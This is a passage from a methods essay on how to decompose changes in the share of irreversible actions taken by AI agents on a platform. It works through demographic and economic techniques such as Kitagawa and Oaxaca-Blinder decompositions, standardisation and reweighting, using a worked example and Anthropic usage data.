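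Sales records can help to classify such a customer. A contract that requires the safeguard suggests that it was a reason for joining. This is less likely if negotiations were nearly complete before the announcement. If sign-ups rose just as much on a plan without the safeguard, it probably wasn't the main attraction.

The analyst should also find out how the customer did the work before. If its staff wrote every message, it has started delegating a risky task. If it used another company's agent with no safeguard, moving to the platform may have reduced the overall risk while raising the platform's own share. Customers who seek out a safeguard may also be unusually cautious, as the drivers who sought out airbags were. If so, their low rates would make the safeguard look more effective than it is.

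### Should the task mix always stay fixed?

It would be simpler to hold the task mix constant every time, using the calculation in a later section. This would make months comparable and reduce noise from shifts in the mix. With the example platform's original rates, if messaging varied between 8% and 12% of actions, the pooled share would move between 0.86% and 1.04% with no change in how anyone handled a task. The analyst also wouldn't have to guess at motives, and a company couldn't decide case by case that every inconvenient increase is a composition effect.

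These are good reasons to publish a fixed-mix share routinely, but it can't detect the risk compensation described here. If existing users shifted toward messaging after the launch until it made up half of their work, and 0.4% of coding actions and 4% of messaging actions were irreversible, then 2.2% of their actions overall would be irreversible. With the task mix held at its original 90% coding, the figure would be 0.76%, lower than before the launch. A company that tracked only the fixed-mix share would report an improvement even though its users were taking more than twice as many irreversible actions as before.

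Holding tasks constant may also remove less variation than expected. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, differences between people explained 27.6% of the variance in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between 11 development activities explained 2.1%. Those figures are for reported autonomy in software work, where tasks are fairly alike, so the mix of tasks matters more on a platform that combines coding with customer messaging. But a company whose users mostly write software would probably learn more by holding users constant.

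The company should therefore report the fixed-mix share next to the existing users' share with the tasks they actually chose. When the evidence can't show why those tasks changed, the company can report a range. On the example platform, the move to messaging added 1,800 irreversible actions, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been a response to the safeguard.

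## Split the change into its parts

The example platform's irreversible-action share rose by 0.80 percentage points, from 0.95% to 1.75%. Changes in the task mix raised the share, while changes in the rates lowered it. A decomposition quantifies each effect so that the two add up to 0.80 points.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard decomposition for rates in 1955, in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates*. When two populations have different death rates, part of the difference may come from their ages and part from different death rates among people of the same age. In agent data, task categories take the place of age groups.

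### Kitagawa's two parts

Take one task category. Let *w* be its fraction of all actions before the launch and *r* its irreversible rate, and let *w′* and *r′* be the same figures after the launch. The category contributed *wr* to the pooled share before and *w′r′* after. Kitagawa's formula splits the difference in two:

*w′r′* − *wr* = (*w′* − *w*) × (*r* + *r′*)/2 + (*r′* − *r*) × (*w* + *w′*)/2

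This split is exact, because the mixed terms *wr′* and *w′r* cancel when you multiply out the right-hand side. Summed over all categories, the first term is the composition effect and the second is the rate effect.

| Task category | Change in fraction × average rate | Change in rate × average fraction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coding | −27.5 points × 0.45% = −0.124 | −0.1 points × 76.25% = −0.076 |
| Customer messaging | +27.5 points × 4.5% = +1.238 | −1 point × 23.75% = −0.238 |
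| **All** | **+1.114** | **−0.314** |

The change in the mix added 1.11 points and the lower rates took back 0.31, which leaves the observed rise of 0.80.

The calculation needs only the total number of actions and the number of irreversible actions in each category. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that a researcher can do it without records on individuals. An outside auditor could therefore check a company's split without seeing any customer's logs.

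Because messaging could only gain what coding lost, the coding row does not mean that the decline of coding lowered the pooled share. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon avoids this misreading by subtracting the overall rate from each category's rate before multiplying. If we subtract 1.35%, the average of the two pooled shares, coding contributes +0.248 and messaging +0.866. The total is still +1.114, but the decline of coding, a low-rate category, now counts as raising the pooled share.

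### The choice of weights

Kitagawa multiplied each change by an average of the figures from the two periods. An analyst could instead use the figures from just one period, but the results would differ.

| Rates used for the composition effect | Mix used for the rate effect | Composition effect | Rate effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before launch | Before launch | +1.24 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
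| After launch | After launch | +0.99 | −0.44 | +0.25 |
| Before launch | After launch | +1.24 | −0.44 | – |
| After launch | Before launch | +0.99 | −0.19 | – |
| Average | Average | +1.11 | −0.31 | – |

Each row adds up to 0.80, but the first two need a third term, the interaction, because the mix and the rates changed together. At the old rates, the shift to messaging would have added 1.24 points. At the old mix, the lower rates would have subtracted 0.19 points. But the additional messaging actions had the new rate of 4%, not the old 5%, so the sum of these two figures overstates the rise by 0.25 points. Kitagawa also published a version that reports the interaction separately.

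In this example, the rate effect is negative whichever weights we use, because both rates fell. When rates move in opposite directions, its sign can depend on the weights. Suppose the messaging rate had fallen from 5% to 4% but the coding rate had risen from 0.5% to 0.7%. The rate effect would be +0.08 at the old mix and −0.25 at the new one. An analyst could then truthfully report either that users had become less careful or that they had become more careful. It's therefore important to publish the rates for each category too.

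Economists who study productivity disagree about whether to use average weights. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, prefer to report the interaction, because average weights let some of the change in the mix into the rate effect, but they note that average weights are less sensitive to random measurement error. If a log misses some of a category's reversible actions in one period, the category's fraction will be too low and its rate too high, and the interaction multiplies these two errors together. Agent logs are imperfect enough that average weights are a sensible default. Whichever weights a company chooses, it should use the same ones every time.

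It's also better to report the parts in percentage points than as percentages of the total. The composition effect on the example platform is 139% of the rise, which is correct but hard to interpret. Ignoring the minus sign would make it 78% of all movement, which sounds reasonable but has no obvious use. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk* (2026), a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, had this problem. Deaths fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality among babies of similar weight contributed −8.01, and a less favourable mix of birthweights contributed +0.45. The researchers had earlier ignored the signs and attributed about 95% of the improvement to the first part, but they withdrew that statement.

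They also repeated the calculation with several years pooled at each end, because the smallest weight groups vary a lot from year to year. The effect of the birthweight mix changed from +0.45 to −0.91. Similarly, if a composition effect changes sign when an analyst makes the periods a few weeks longer, the analyst shouldn't build an argument on it.

### Existing users, entrants and leavers

Kitagawa's composition effect of +1.11 combines the arrival of the new customer with the existing users' move toward messaging. The company needs to separate the two because the existing users may have moved in response to the safeguard.

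Economists have a similar problem with the productivity of an industry, which is an average over its firms. It can rise because firms improve, because the better ones grow, or because firms enter and leave. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, compare entrants and leavers with the firms that stay throughout. In terms of irreversible actions, the change in the pooled share is the sum of three parts:

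- **Existing users:** their later share minus their earlier share.
- **Entrants:** their fraction of later actions × (their share − existing users' later share).
- **Leavers:** their fraction of earlier actions × (existing users' earlier share − leavers' share).

On the example platform, existing users contribute 0.94 − 0.95 = −0.01 points, and the entrant contributes 0.5 × (2.56 − 0.94) = +0.81 points. No users leave in this example, but departures can matter just as much on other platforms. If a customer with a 2% share accounts for a tenth of all actions and then cancels, while everyone else stays at 1%, the pooled share falls from 1.1% to 1.0%, although nobody has become more careful.

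Older formulas measure every group against one common benchmark. Melitz and Polanec compare their formula with three of these, and the choice of formula makes a large difference on the example platform.

| Benchmark | Existing users | Entrant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | −0.48 | +1.28 |
| Average of the two pooled shares (1.35%) | +0.195 | +0.605 |
| Earlier pooled share (0.95%) | −0.005 | +0.805 |
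| Existing users' own share in the same period | −0.01 | +0.81 |

With a benchmark of zero, every entrant appears to raise the pooled share, no matter how careful. If the benchmark is the average of the two pooled shares, existing users contribute +0.195 even though their own share fell. The earlier pooled share, which Foster and colleagues use in their preferred method, works well here only because existing users barely changed.

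Suppose instead that existing users' share had doubled from 1% to 2%, and that entrants with the same 2% share made up half of later actions. The pooled share would be 2% with or without the entrants. Foster and colleagues' formula would still attribute half of the increase to the entrants, hiding half of a real change in existing users' behaviour. Melitz and Polanec's formula would attribute none of the increase to the entrants.

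The difference can be large in real data. In Slovenian manufacturing, output per worker rose by nearly half between 1995 and 2000. New firms were less productive than established ones throughout, so they held the average down. Melitz and Polanec estimate that entry contributed −2.25 points. The formula with an average benchmark gives +4.08, and the one with the earlier benchmark gives +9.90.

The time between the two periods also affects the result. In the American data that Foster and colleagues review, factories opened within the past year accounted for about 1% of employment, and those opened within the past ten years accounted for 26%. AI products grow much faster than factories. After a year, existing users may account for so few actions that a change in their behaviour hardly affects the pooled share, so the report should show their own share separately.

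The existing users' combined share can also change just because some of them become more active, as in the example of Ana and Ben. Melitz and Polanec address the same problem for firms by splitting the change among established firms into the change in their simple average productivity and the change in how concentrated activity is in the more productive ones.

### The order of the steps

To separate the existing users' rates from their choice of tasks, we can change one thing at a time and recalculate the pooled share after each step:

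1. Start with the existing users before the launch, at 0.95%.
2. Give them their later rates but keep their earlier task mix. The share falls to 0.76%, a change of −0.19.
3. Give them their later task mix, with messaging at 15%. The share rises to 0.94%, a change of +0.18.
4. Add the new customer. The share rises to 1.75%, a change of +0.81.

The last two steps add up to +0.99, which is the composition effect at the later rates. All of the new customer's +0.81 comes from its task mix, because its rates in both categories match the existing users' rates. If 4.5% of its messaging actions had been irreversible instead of 4%, it would have contributed +0.96, with 0.81 from its mix and 0.15 from its higher rate.

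The size of each part depends on the order of the steps.

| Order | Lower rates among existing users | Their move to messaging | New customer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rates, tasks, customer | −0.19 | +0.18 | +0.81 |
| Tasks, rates, customer | −0.235 | +0.225 | +0.81 |
| Customer, rates, tasks | −0.095 | +0.09 | +0.805 |

If the task mix changes first, the move to messaging contributes more because it is calculated at the old, higher rates. Adding the new customer first halves the contributions of changes among existing users, because those users then make up only half of the actions.

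We can avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, recommend it for business metrics because the parts always add up to the total change and a factor that makes no difference in any order gets zero. With only two factors, the mix and the rates, averaging over both orders gives Kitagawa's formula. For the three factors here, the averages over the six possible orders are −0.16, +0.15 and +0.80, which add up to 0.80 before rounding.

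Zhou, Janzing and colleagues object that if events can only have happened in one order, the Shapley value includes impossible orders in its average. Averaging would also make the existing users' figures depend on the size of the new customer, which is unrelated to how those users behave. For a question about existing users, it's better to add the customer last and report both orders of the other two steps. The existing users' lower rates then contribute between −0.19 and −0.235, and their move to messaging contributes between +0.18 and +0.225.

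### Leave out one customer at a time

Melitz and Polanec define the contribution of entrants as the difference that removing them would make. An analyst can check any customer the same way, by removing it from both periods and recalculating the change, then putting it back before testing the next. On the example platform, the pooled share rises by 0.80 points with every customer included and falls by 0.01 points without the new customer.

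A short formula shows which customers can have much influence in a given period. If a customer took *n* of the *N* actions and has a share of *p*, while the pooled share is *P*, then:

pooled share without the customer − *P* = (*P* − *p*) × *n* ÷ (*N* − *n*)

A customer has to be both large and unusual to matter. The check should also cover existing users separately, because a large new customer can dominate the overall change and obscure the effect of an existing one. Suppose an existing customer, a retailer, took 100,000 actions in each period, and its irreversible actions rose from 1,000 to 2,800. Leaving it out would reduce the platform's overall rise only from 0.80 to 0.75 percentage points. Among existing users, though, the irreversible share would fall from 0.94% to 0.73% instead of staying almost flat. The retailer would have hidden a considerable improvement in safety among most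 existing users.

Leaving out customers one at a time can miss the combined effect of a group of similar customers. If two identical customers with 500,000 actions each had joined in place of the single entrant, removing either one would lower the rise by only 0.27 points, while removing both would lower it by 0.81. It helps to repeat the check with whole groups, such as all entrants or all customers in one industry. The results for individual customers don't add up to the total, so they can't replace the decomposition.

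### Many characteristics at once

Besides task category, an analyst may want to account for customer size, product and whether the agent was running unattended. Putting every combination in its own category would soon leave too few actions in each.

Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a solution in 1973, in studies of pay differences. They fitted a regression to each group, which is a formula that predicts an outcome from several characteristics. Applied to two periods, with the weights that Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, use, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition has two parts:

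- **Explained part:** the change in each characteristic's average × its old coefficient.
- **Unexplained part:** the change in the constant, plus each characteristic's new average × the change in its coefficient.

The explained part of the change is a composition effect, and the unexplained part is a rate effect. In an invented example, each action has a baseline 0.4% chance of being irreversible. Before a launch, customer messaging adds 4 percentage points to that chance and running unattended adds 1. After the launch, messaging adds 3 points and running unattended adds 1.5. Messaging also grows from 10% to 20% of actions, and unattended work from 20% to 40%. The overall share of irreversible actions rises from 1.0% to 1.6%.

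| Characteristic | From the change in its average | From the change in its coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messaging | 10% × 4 = +0.4 | 20% × −1 = −0.2 |
| Running unattended | 20% × 1 = +0.2 | 40% × 0.5 = +0.2 |
| **All** | **+0.6** | **0** |

The overall rate effect is zero because messaging became safer while unattended work became riskier, and the two changes cancel out. A company that looked only at the totals would miss a problem with unattended agents.

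Kitagawa's formula is a special case of this method. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is categorical, and the analyst uses ordinary linear regression and matching weights.

The rows in the unexplained part need careful interpretation because they can depend on which category is the baseline. With coding as the baseline on the example platform, the later mix gives a rate effect of −0.44, with −0.10 from the constant and −0.34 from messaging. With messaging as the baseline, the constant contributes −1.00 and coding contributes +0.56. The total is still −0.44, but coding now appears to have become riskier even though its rate fell. Economists call this dependence on the baseline the omitted-group problem.

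Fortin and colleagues explain that the overall split also remains valid when users differ in unmeasured traits, as long as those traits are related to the measured ones in the same way in both groups. For example, the split is still valid if hurried users prefer messaging to the same degree in both periods. But if the newcomers who send messages are more hurried than the earlier users who did, the difference will end up in the unexplained part and look like a loss of care.

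### How much more people delegate in Claude Code

Anthropic published a decomposition of this kind in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index. It rated how much Anthropic's model decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Conversations in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in the chat app and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap, or 0.25 points, came from people delegating more when producing the same kinds of output. The remaining 0.12 points or so came from a different mix of outputs.

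The first part doesn't depend on one or two kinds of work, since autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output. For scripts and code snippets, the gap was 0.53 points. Anthropic doesn't say which weights it used. Scripts are probably more common in Claude Code, in which case weighting by its mix would give that large gap more influence than weighting by the chat app's mix. The two-thirds figure is therefore best treated as rough.

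Anthropic also considered whether the choice of model explained the gap. Opus, one of its most capable models, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. Among conversations with the smaller Sonnet model, Claude Code was still 0.26 points ahead, so the choice of model is unlikely to be the main reason. But we can't attribute the remaining 0.11 points to the model, because people may choose Sonnet for different work.

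This comparison is between products, not dates, and people choose a product to suit the job. Someone may open Claude Code because they want to hand over a whole task. We therefore can't infer from the 0.25 points how much more a chat user would delegate after switching, or whether anyone's habits have changed.

In the same report, Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations use more tokens, and that the mix of outputs explains about 44% of that relationship. The rest, more than half, arises within the same kinds of output, so adjusting for output type alone would not explain it.

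### Why the average task gained less value

Published figures sometimes don't provide enough detail to split a change in an average into its parts. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the average value rose by 27% overall, and by 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it.

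The average grew less than any of these three kinds of work. The other six kinds in the study may have gained less, so the gap doesn't show that people moved toward lower-value tasks, even though the mix of sessions also changed over those months. For example, if the three kinds accounted for 70% of the total value in October and grew by 36% on average, while the other six didn't grow at all, the overall average would rise by about 25% with no change in the mix.

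| Growth in value of the other kinds of work | Growth in the average if the mix had not changed | What the mix must have done to give 27% |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0% | 25% | Raised the average slightly |
| 6% | 27% | Nothing |
| 36% | 36% | Lowered the average by about 7% |

Anthropic says that values rose in almost every kind of work. This is compatible with all three rows, so the composition effect could be positive, negative or zero. To calculate it, we would need the average value and the fraction of sessions for each of the nine kinds of work in both months. Growth rates aren't enough, because the effect of moving sessions from fixing to writing depends on which of the two is worth more.

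The figures indicate that building, operating and fixing tasks each became more valuable, so a change in the mix of these three kinds can't explain the whole rise. This conclusion depends on price estimates that Anthropic calls coarse.

### Accounting and causes

A decomposition shows where a change appears, but not what produced it. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives both Kitagawa's formula and the Oaxaca-Blinder method from the rule for the change in a product. Frank calls the resulting split purely descriptive until someone adds assumptions about causes.

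Frank's main example is an old dispute in biology. Ronald Fisher split the change in a population's average fitness into two parts, one from changes in gene frequencies, with each gene's effect held constant, and one from changes in those effects. He credited only the first part to natural selection. Critics objected that selection can also alter a gene's effect by changing which other genes are common. Similarly, a safeguard might lower the rates and also encourage users to delegate more messages, so its influence would appear in two rows of the table.

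Attributing +0.81 to the new customer also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same without that customer. Fortin and colleagues give the example of trade unions. Abolishing them would probably change the wages of non-union workers too, so today's non-union wages don't show what everyone would earn without unions. Similarly, the example platform's company may have improved its messaging tools to win the new contract. If that is why the existing users' messaging rate fell from 5% to 4%, part of their improvement is also an effect of the new customer.

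A rate effect can come from differences in record-keeping. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* (2026) uses Kitagawa's method to compare deaths among women and men, and warns that it can't distinguish a difference in medical care from a difference in how doctors fill in death certificates. Replacing the classifier that identifies irreversible actions would create the same problem, because a change in labeling could look like a change in care.

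Methods that model causes directly can also fail. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues compared a simple decomposition with one based on a causal diagram, using the revenue of two sellers on a shopping site. For one seller, the two methods swapped the contributions of page views and the conversion rate, and the researchers couldn't tell from the real data which was right. In simulations with known answers, the simple method failed when one factor influenced another. The causal method ranked the factors correctly when it had the right diagram but failed when it had a wrong one. It was also unreliable with only 30 observations, about a month of daily figures.

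A decomposition still helps analysts decide what to investigate, as Fortin and colleagues note. If differences in occupation account for much of a pay gap, the next step is to study how people end up in those occupations. On the example platform, the new customer's +0.81 is by far the largest part, so the analyst should start with that customer. Risk compensation among existing users could appear only in the two smaller parts, −0.19 and +0.18.

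## Recalculate the share for a fixed task mix

A decomposition explains the change between two dates. A company that reports its irreversible-action share every month also needs a figure that changes only when the rates within each type of task change. It can use the fixed-mix share, which is the share it would have recorded if its task mix had stayed at a chosen standard. Statisticians call this calculation direct standardisation, and health agencies use it to compare death rates in places with older and younger populations.

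The analyst picks a standard mix and applies each period's rates to it:

fixed-mix share = sum over categories of (category's fraction in the standard mix × category's rate in the period)

With the example platform's pre-launch mix as the standard, the later share is 90% × 0.4% + 10% × 4% = 0.76%.

| Standard mix | Before launch | After launch | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
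| Before launch (10% messaging) | 0.95% | 0.76% | −0.19 | −20% |
| After launch (37.5% messaging) | 2.19% | 1.75% | −0.44 | −20% |

The platform recorded two of these four shares, 0.95% and 1.75%. The other two are hypothetical. The relative change is the same in both rows because both rates fell by a fifth.

A fixed-mix share is hard to interpret without knowing which task mix was used as the standard. If a company announced its fixed-mix share as "0.76% of our agents' actions are irreversible", it would be wrong, because the actual share after the launch was 1.75%.

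### Choosing the standard

When the rates in different categories move in opposite directions, whether the share appears to rise or fall can depend on the standard task mix chosen. Suppose again that the messaging rate had fallen from 5% to 4% while the coding rate had risen from 0.5% to 0.7%.

| Messaging in the standard mix | Before launch | After launch |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.95% | 1.03% |
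| 16.7% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 37.5% | 2.19% | 1.94% |

The break-even messaging share is the rise in the coding rate divided by the sum of that rise and the fall in the messaging rate, or 0.2 ÷ 1.2 = 16.7%. The recalculated share rises if the standard has less messaging than that and falls if it has more. As with the decomposition, the company should also publish the rate for each category.

The choice of mix usually depends on the purpose of the figure. The old mix shows how a company's original business would look at today's rates, but it becomes less relevant as the business changes. A standard with 10% messaging is a poor match for a platform where messaging is now more than a third of the work. The latest mix is more relevant, but if the company updates it every month, the figures for different months are no longer comparable. A reasonable compromise is to use the mix from a full year,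 which averages out seasonal work such as tax returns, and keep it for a set time. When the company adopts a new standard, it should recalculate the earlier months too.

If the average of the two mixes is the standard, the share is 1.57% before the launch and 1.26% after it. The difference of −0.31 points is the rate effect in Kitagawa's decomposition, so a company that already publishes that decomposition may prefer this standard for comparing two periods.

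Comparisons between companies require a shared standard. If two companies had the example platform's later rates, but one used a standard with 10% messaging and the other a standard with 50%, the first would report 0.76% and the second 2.2%. As with groupings, companies should choose the standard before calculating the results.

### Expected and actual counts

Direct standardisation needs a reliable rate for every category in every period. A small customer may have only a few dozen actions in some categories, too few for a reliable rate. Indirect standardisation avoids this problem by applying the old rates to the new actions. This gives the number of irreversible actions to expect if only the mix and volume had changed, which the analyst compares with the actual count.

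| Users after launch | Expected at the old rates | Actual | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing users | 11,750 | 9,400 | 0.80 |
| Entrant | 32,000 | 25,600 | 0.80 |
| **All** | **43,750** | **35,000** | **0.80** |

For the whole platform, 1,250,000 × 0.5% + 750,000 × 5% = 43,750. The ratio of 0.80 means the platform had 20% fewer irreversible actions than the old rates would have produced on the same work.

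The method works for a customer of almost any size. At the old rates, we would expect 5 + 10 = 15 irreversible actions from a customer with 1,000 coding actions and 200 messaging actions. If the customer had 24, the ratio would be 1.6, which is worth investigating but doesn't prove carelessness. Even if every action were independent, chance alone would produce 24 or more about 2% of the time, so a platform with 100 such customers should expect about two of them to have a ratio this high.

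However, the ratios for two customers aren't strictly comparable, because each uses that customer's own task mix. Suppose two customers have identical habits: 1% of their coding actions are irreversible, twice the old rate, and 5% of their messaging actions are, the same as the old rate. The customer that does 90% coding has an irreversible share of 1.4% against an expected 0.95%, a ratio of 1.47. The customer that does 90% messaging has 4.6% against an expected 4.55%, a ratio of 1.01. Ranking by ratio would make the coding customer look much more careless, though both have the same rate for each type of task. Indirect standardisation is good for deciding whether a customer departs from the old rates on its own work, but direct standardisation is better for ranking customers with enough data.

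### Comparing countries with different task mixes

In their September 2025 report, Appel and colleagues used expected shares to examine whether people in some countries delegate more to Claude than people in others. A simple comparison of automation shares would partly reflect differences in the work people use Claude for. For example, coding was over half of use in India but about a third globally.

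They also wanted to know whether automation was related to how widely a country uses Claude. For this they divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. The resulting index was 3.62 for the United States and 0.27 for India. The analysis had four steps:

1. For each country, multiply each task's share of conversations by the global automation rate for that task, and add up the results. This is the country's expected automation share.
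2. Fit a regression that predicts countries' actual automation shares from their expected ones, and keep the residuals, which are the differences between the actual shares and the predictions.
3. Fit a second regression that predicts the usage index from the expected automation share, and keep those residuals too.
4. Test whether the two sets of residuals are related.

The regression estimates from the data how the actual share varies with the expected share. Subtracting the expected share from the actual one would be simpler, but it would assume that a country with an expected share one point higher should also have an actual share exactly one point higher. The third step matters because usage is related to task mix, as countries that use Claude less also tend to do more coding. Removing the task mix from both variables leaves only the part of each that can't be predicted from the task mix.

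Countries with heavier use had less automation. If a country's usage index was one unit higher than its task mix predicted, its automation share was about 3.1 percentage points lower than predicted. Differences in usage accounted for 39% of the remaining variation in automation.

The result is good evidence that the broad task mix doesn't explain the differences between countries, but weaker evidence about why they exist. Appel and colleagues speculate that culture and economic conditions matter, or that a country's early adopters of AI tend to delegate more. The comparison covers different people in different countries in a single week, so it can't show that anyone delegates less as AI use spreads. The task mix is also uncertain for countries with few conversations. The analysis included countries with as few as 200, where at most 13 tasks could have met the privacy threshold of 15 conversations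 each.

### Weights from estimated probabilities

An analyst may want to control for the task category, the product, the customer's size and industry, and whether the agent ran unattended, all at the same time. They can weight each action so that the later data as a whole resemble the earlier data in these respects, instead of putting every combination in its own category.

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, developed this approach to estimate what American wages in 1988 would have looked like if workers' characteristics had stayed as they were in 1979. For example, union membership among men with 12 years of education and 10 to 30 years of experience fell from 47% to 35%. To restore the 47% rate, each union member in the 1988 data gets a weight of 0.47 ÷ 0.35 = 1.34, and each non-member gets 0.53 ÷ 0.65 = 0.82.

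With many characteristics, the analyst pools the two periods and fits a model that estimates how likely an observation with given characteristics is to come from the earlier one. DiNardo and colleagues used a probit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, with education, experience, industry, occupation, race and part-time work among the characteristics. The weight for each later observation is:

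weight = (probability of earlier period ÷ probability of later period, given the characteristics) × (later observations ÷ earlier observations)

With task category as the only characteristic, this gives the same answer as direct standardisation. The example platform's pooled data contain 100,000 messaging actions from before the launch and 750,000 from after it, so the weight for a later messaging action is (100,000 ÷ 750,000) × 2 = 0.27. The weight for a later coding action is (900,000 ÷ 1,250,000) × 2 = 1.44. The weighted data contain 7,200 irreversible coding actions and 8,000 irreversible messaging actions out of 2,000,000 actions, a combined share of 0.76%.

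The weights can adjust a whole distribution as well as its average. DiNardo and colleagues used theirs to recalculate the distribution of wages and see which workers a change had affected. A company could likewise check whether the most permissive 1% of its users had become more permissive, even if the average had barely changed.

After weighting, the later data should match the earlier data on every characteristic, including important combinations such as unattended messaging. If they don't, the weighting model is too simple. The model should also leave out mediators of the safeguard's effect, unless the analyst wants to remove the part of the effect that passes through them. DiNardo and colleagues' calculation, like a decomposition, assumes that a different mix of workers wouldn't have changed what each kind of worker earned.

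### Raking to known totals

Sometimes the company has kept only summary reports of the earlier actions. These may show that 90% of the actions were coding and 70% came from individual subscribers, but not how many were coding actions by individual subscribers. Raking finds weights for the later actions that match several such percentages at once. The analyst adjusts the weights to match one percentage, then the other, and repeats until both hold.

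In this invented example, the target is 90% coding and 70% individual subscribers.

| Type of action | Later data | After matching tasks | After matching subscribers | Final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding, individual | 30% | 45.0% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
| Coding, business | 30% | 45.0% | 25.7% | 24.7% |
| Messaging, individual | 10% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Messaging, business | 30% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 5.3% |

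Matching the subscribers changes the task mix slightly, to 92% coding, and a few more rounds of matching remove the discrepancy. The weight for each type of action is its final percentage divided by its original one. For coding by individuals, this is 65.3 ÷ 30 = 2.18.

The totals don't show how the two characteristics were related in the earlier period, so raking carries over their later relationship, in which businesses do a disproportionate amount of the messaging. If individual subscribers had sent nearly all of the earlier messages, the final column would be wrong even though it matches both totals. The error matters only if businesses and individuals have different irreversible rates on the same task, which you can check in the later data.

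### Categories with no earlier rate

New features create task categories that didn't exist in the first period. Suppose the example platform's agent can now issue refunds, and the later mix is 60% coding, 35% messaging and 5% refunds. If 20% of refund actions are irreversible and the rates for coding and messaging are still 0.4% and 4%, the pooled share is 2.64%. If the analyst uses the old mix as the standard, refunds have zero weight, so the fixed-mix share is 0.76% however carelessly people issue them. Using the new mix instead requires a first-period rate for refunds, which doesn't exist.

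One option is to calculate bounds. Coding and messaging would have contributed 2.05 points at the old rates. The earlier refund rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%, so the earlier share lies between 2.05% and 7.05%. The later share of 2.64% falls inside that range, so the bounds alone can't show whether things improved. That depends on whether the earlier refund rate would have been above or below 11.8%. If similar platforms have rates between 15% and 30%, the range narrows to between 2.80% and 3.55%, and the later share is an improvement.

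The analyst can instead restrict the comparison to categories that exist in both periods. Without refunds, the share falls from 2.16% to 1.73%. This requires no guesses but leaves out 38% of the later irreversible actions. A company that restricts its comparison should say how much it has excluded, especially since new features are often the risky ones.

A third approach, chaining, works for more than two periods. The analyst compares each period only with the one before it, using the categories they share, and multiplies the ratios together. From the first period to the second, coding and messaging give a ratio of 0.80. If the refund rate then falls from 20% to 16% in a third period and nothing else changes, the share at the second period's mix falls from 2.64% to 2.44%, a ratio of 0.92. The index goes from 100 to 80 to 74. Refunds enter the index as soon as they have two periods of data.

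A chained index can drift, however. Suppose coding stays at a 0.5% rate, while messaging goes from 10% of actions at a 5% rate to 50% of actions at a 4% rate, and then returns to its original share and rate. If each link uses the earlier period's mix, the index falls from 100 to 89 and then rises to 109, although the third period is identical to the first. The fall in the messaging rate lowers the index only slightly because that link gives messaging a 10% weight, while the rise has a larger effect because the next link gives it a 50% weight. Using the average of the two mixes in each link removes the drift in this example, but not always over longer series. Chaining is the best choice for a monthly chart on a platform that keeps adding features, as long as the analyst occasionally compares the first and last periods directly.

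Fixing the split between coding and messaging also does not correct for changes within a category. In the earlier example of billing notices, the fixed-mix share would rise from 0.95% to 1.25%.

### Large weights and few customers

Weighting has a cost in precision, because actions with small weights add little information. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys:

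effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

On the example platform, the weights of 1.44 and 0.27 make the 2,000,000 later actions about as informative as 1.51 million unweighted ones, which is a modest loss. The loss can be much larger when a once-common category is rare in the later data. If messaging had gone from half of all actions to 1%, each later messaging action would need a weight of 50, and a later sample of 100,000 actions would be only about as informative as 4,000 unweighted ones. Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights, which makes the result steadier but leaves the mix only partly corrected. Merging the rare category with a similar one is often better.

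For most platforms, the number of customers limits precision far more than the weights do. A customer sets up its agent once, and the same instructions and approval rules govern thousands of actions, so those actions aren't independent evidence. Suppose 100 customers take 20,000 actions each, and the correlation between the outcomes of two actions by the same customer is 0.01. The usual adjustment divides the 2,000,000 actions by 1 + 19,999 × 0.01, or about 201, which leaves the equivalent of about 10,000 independent actions. The standard error of a 0.76% share would be about 0.09 percentage points rather than 0.007. The fall of 0.19 points on the example platform would be only about twice the standard error, even without counting the uncertainty in the earlier figure.

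One dominant customer makes the problem worse. If the example platform's existing users belonged to 99 customers of equal size, the new customer would still account for half of all actions. Kish's formula, with each customer weighted by its number of actions, then gives an effective number of about four customers. But the fixed-mix share in this example doesn't depend on the new customer, because the existing users' rates alone also give 0.76%.

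### Tesla's Autopilot

Crash statistics for automated vehicles pose a similar problem, since crashes per mile depend heavily on which miles the vehicles drive. In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for its cars with and without Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Over the following 11 quarters, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

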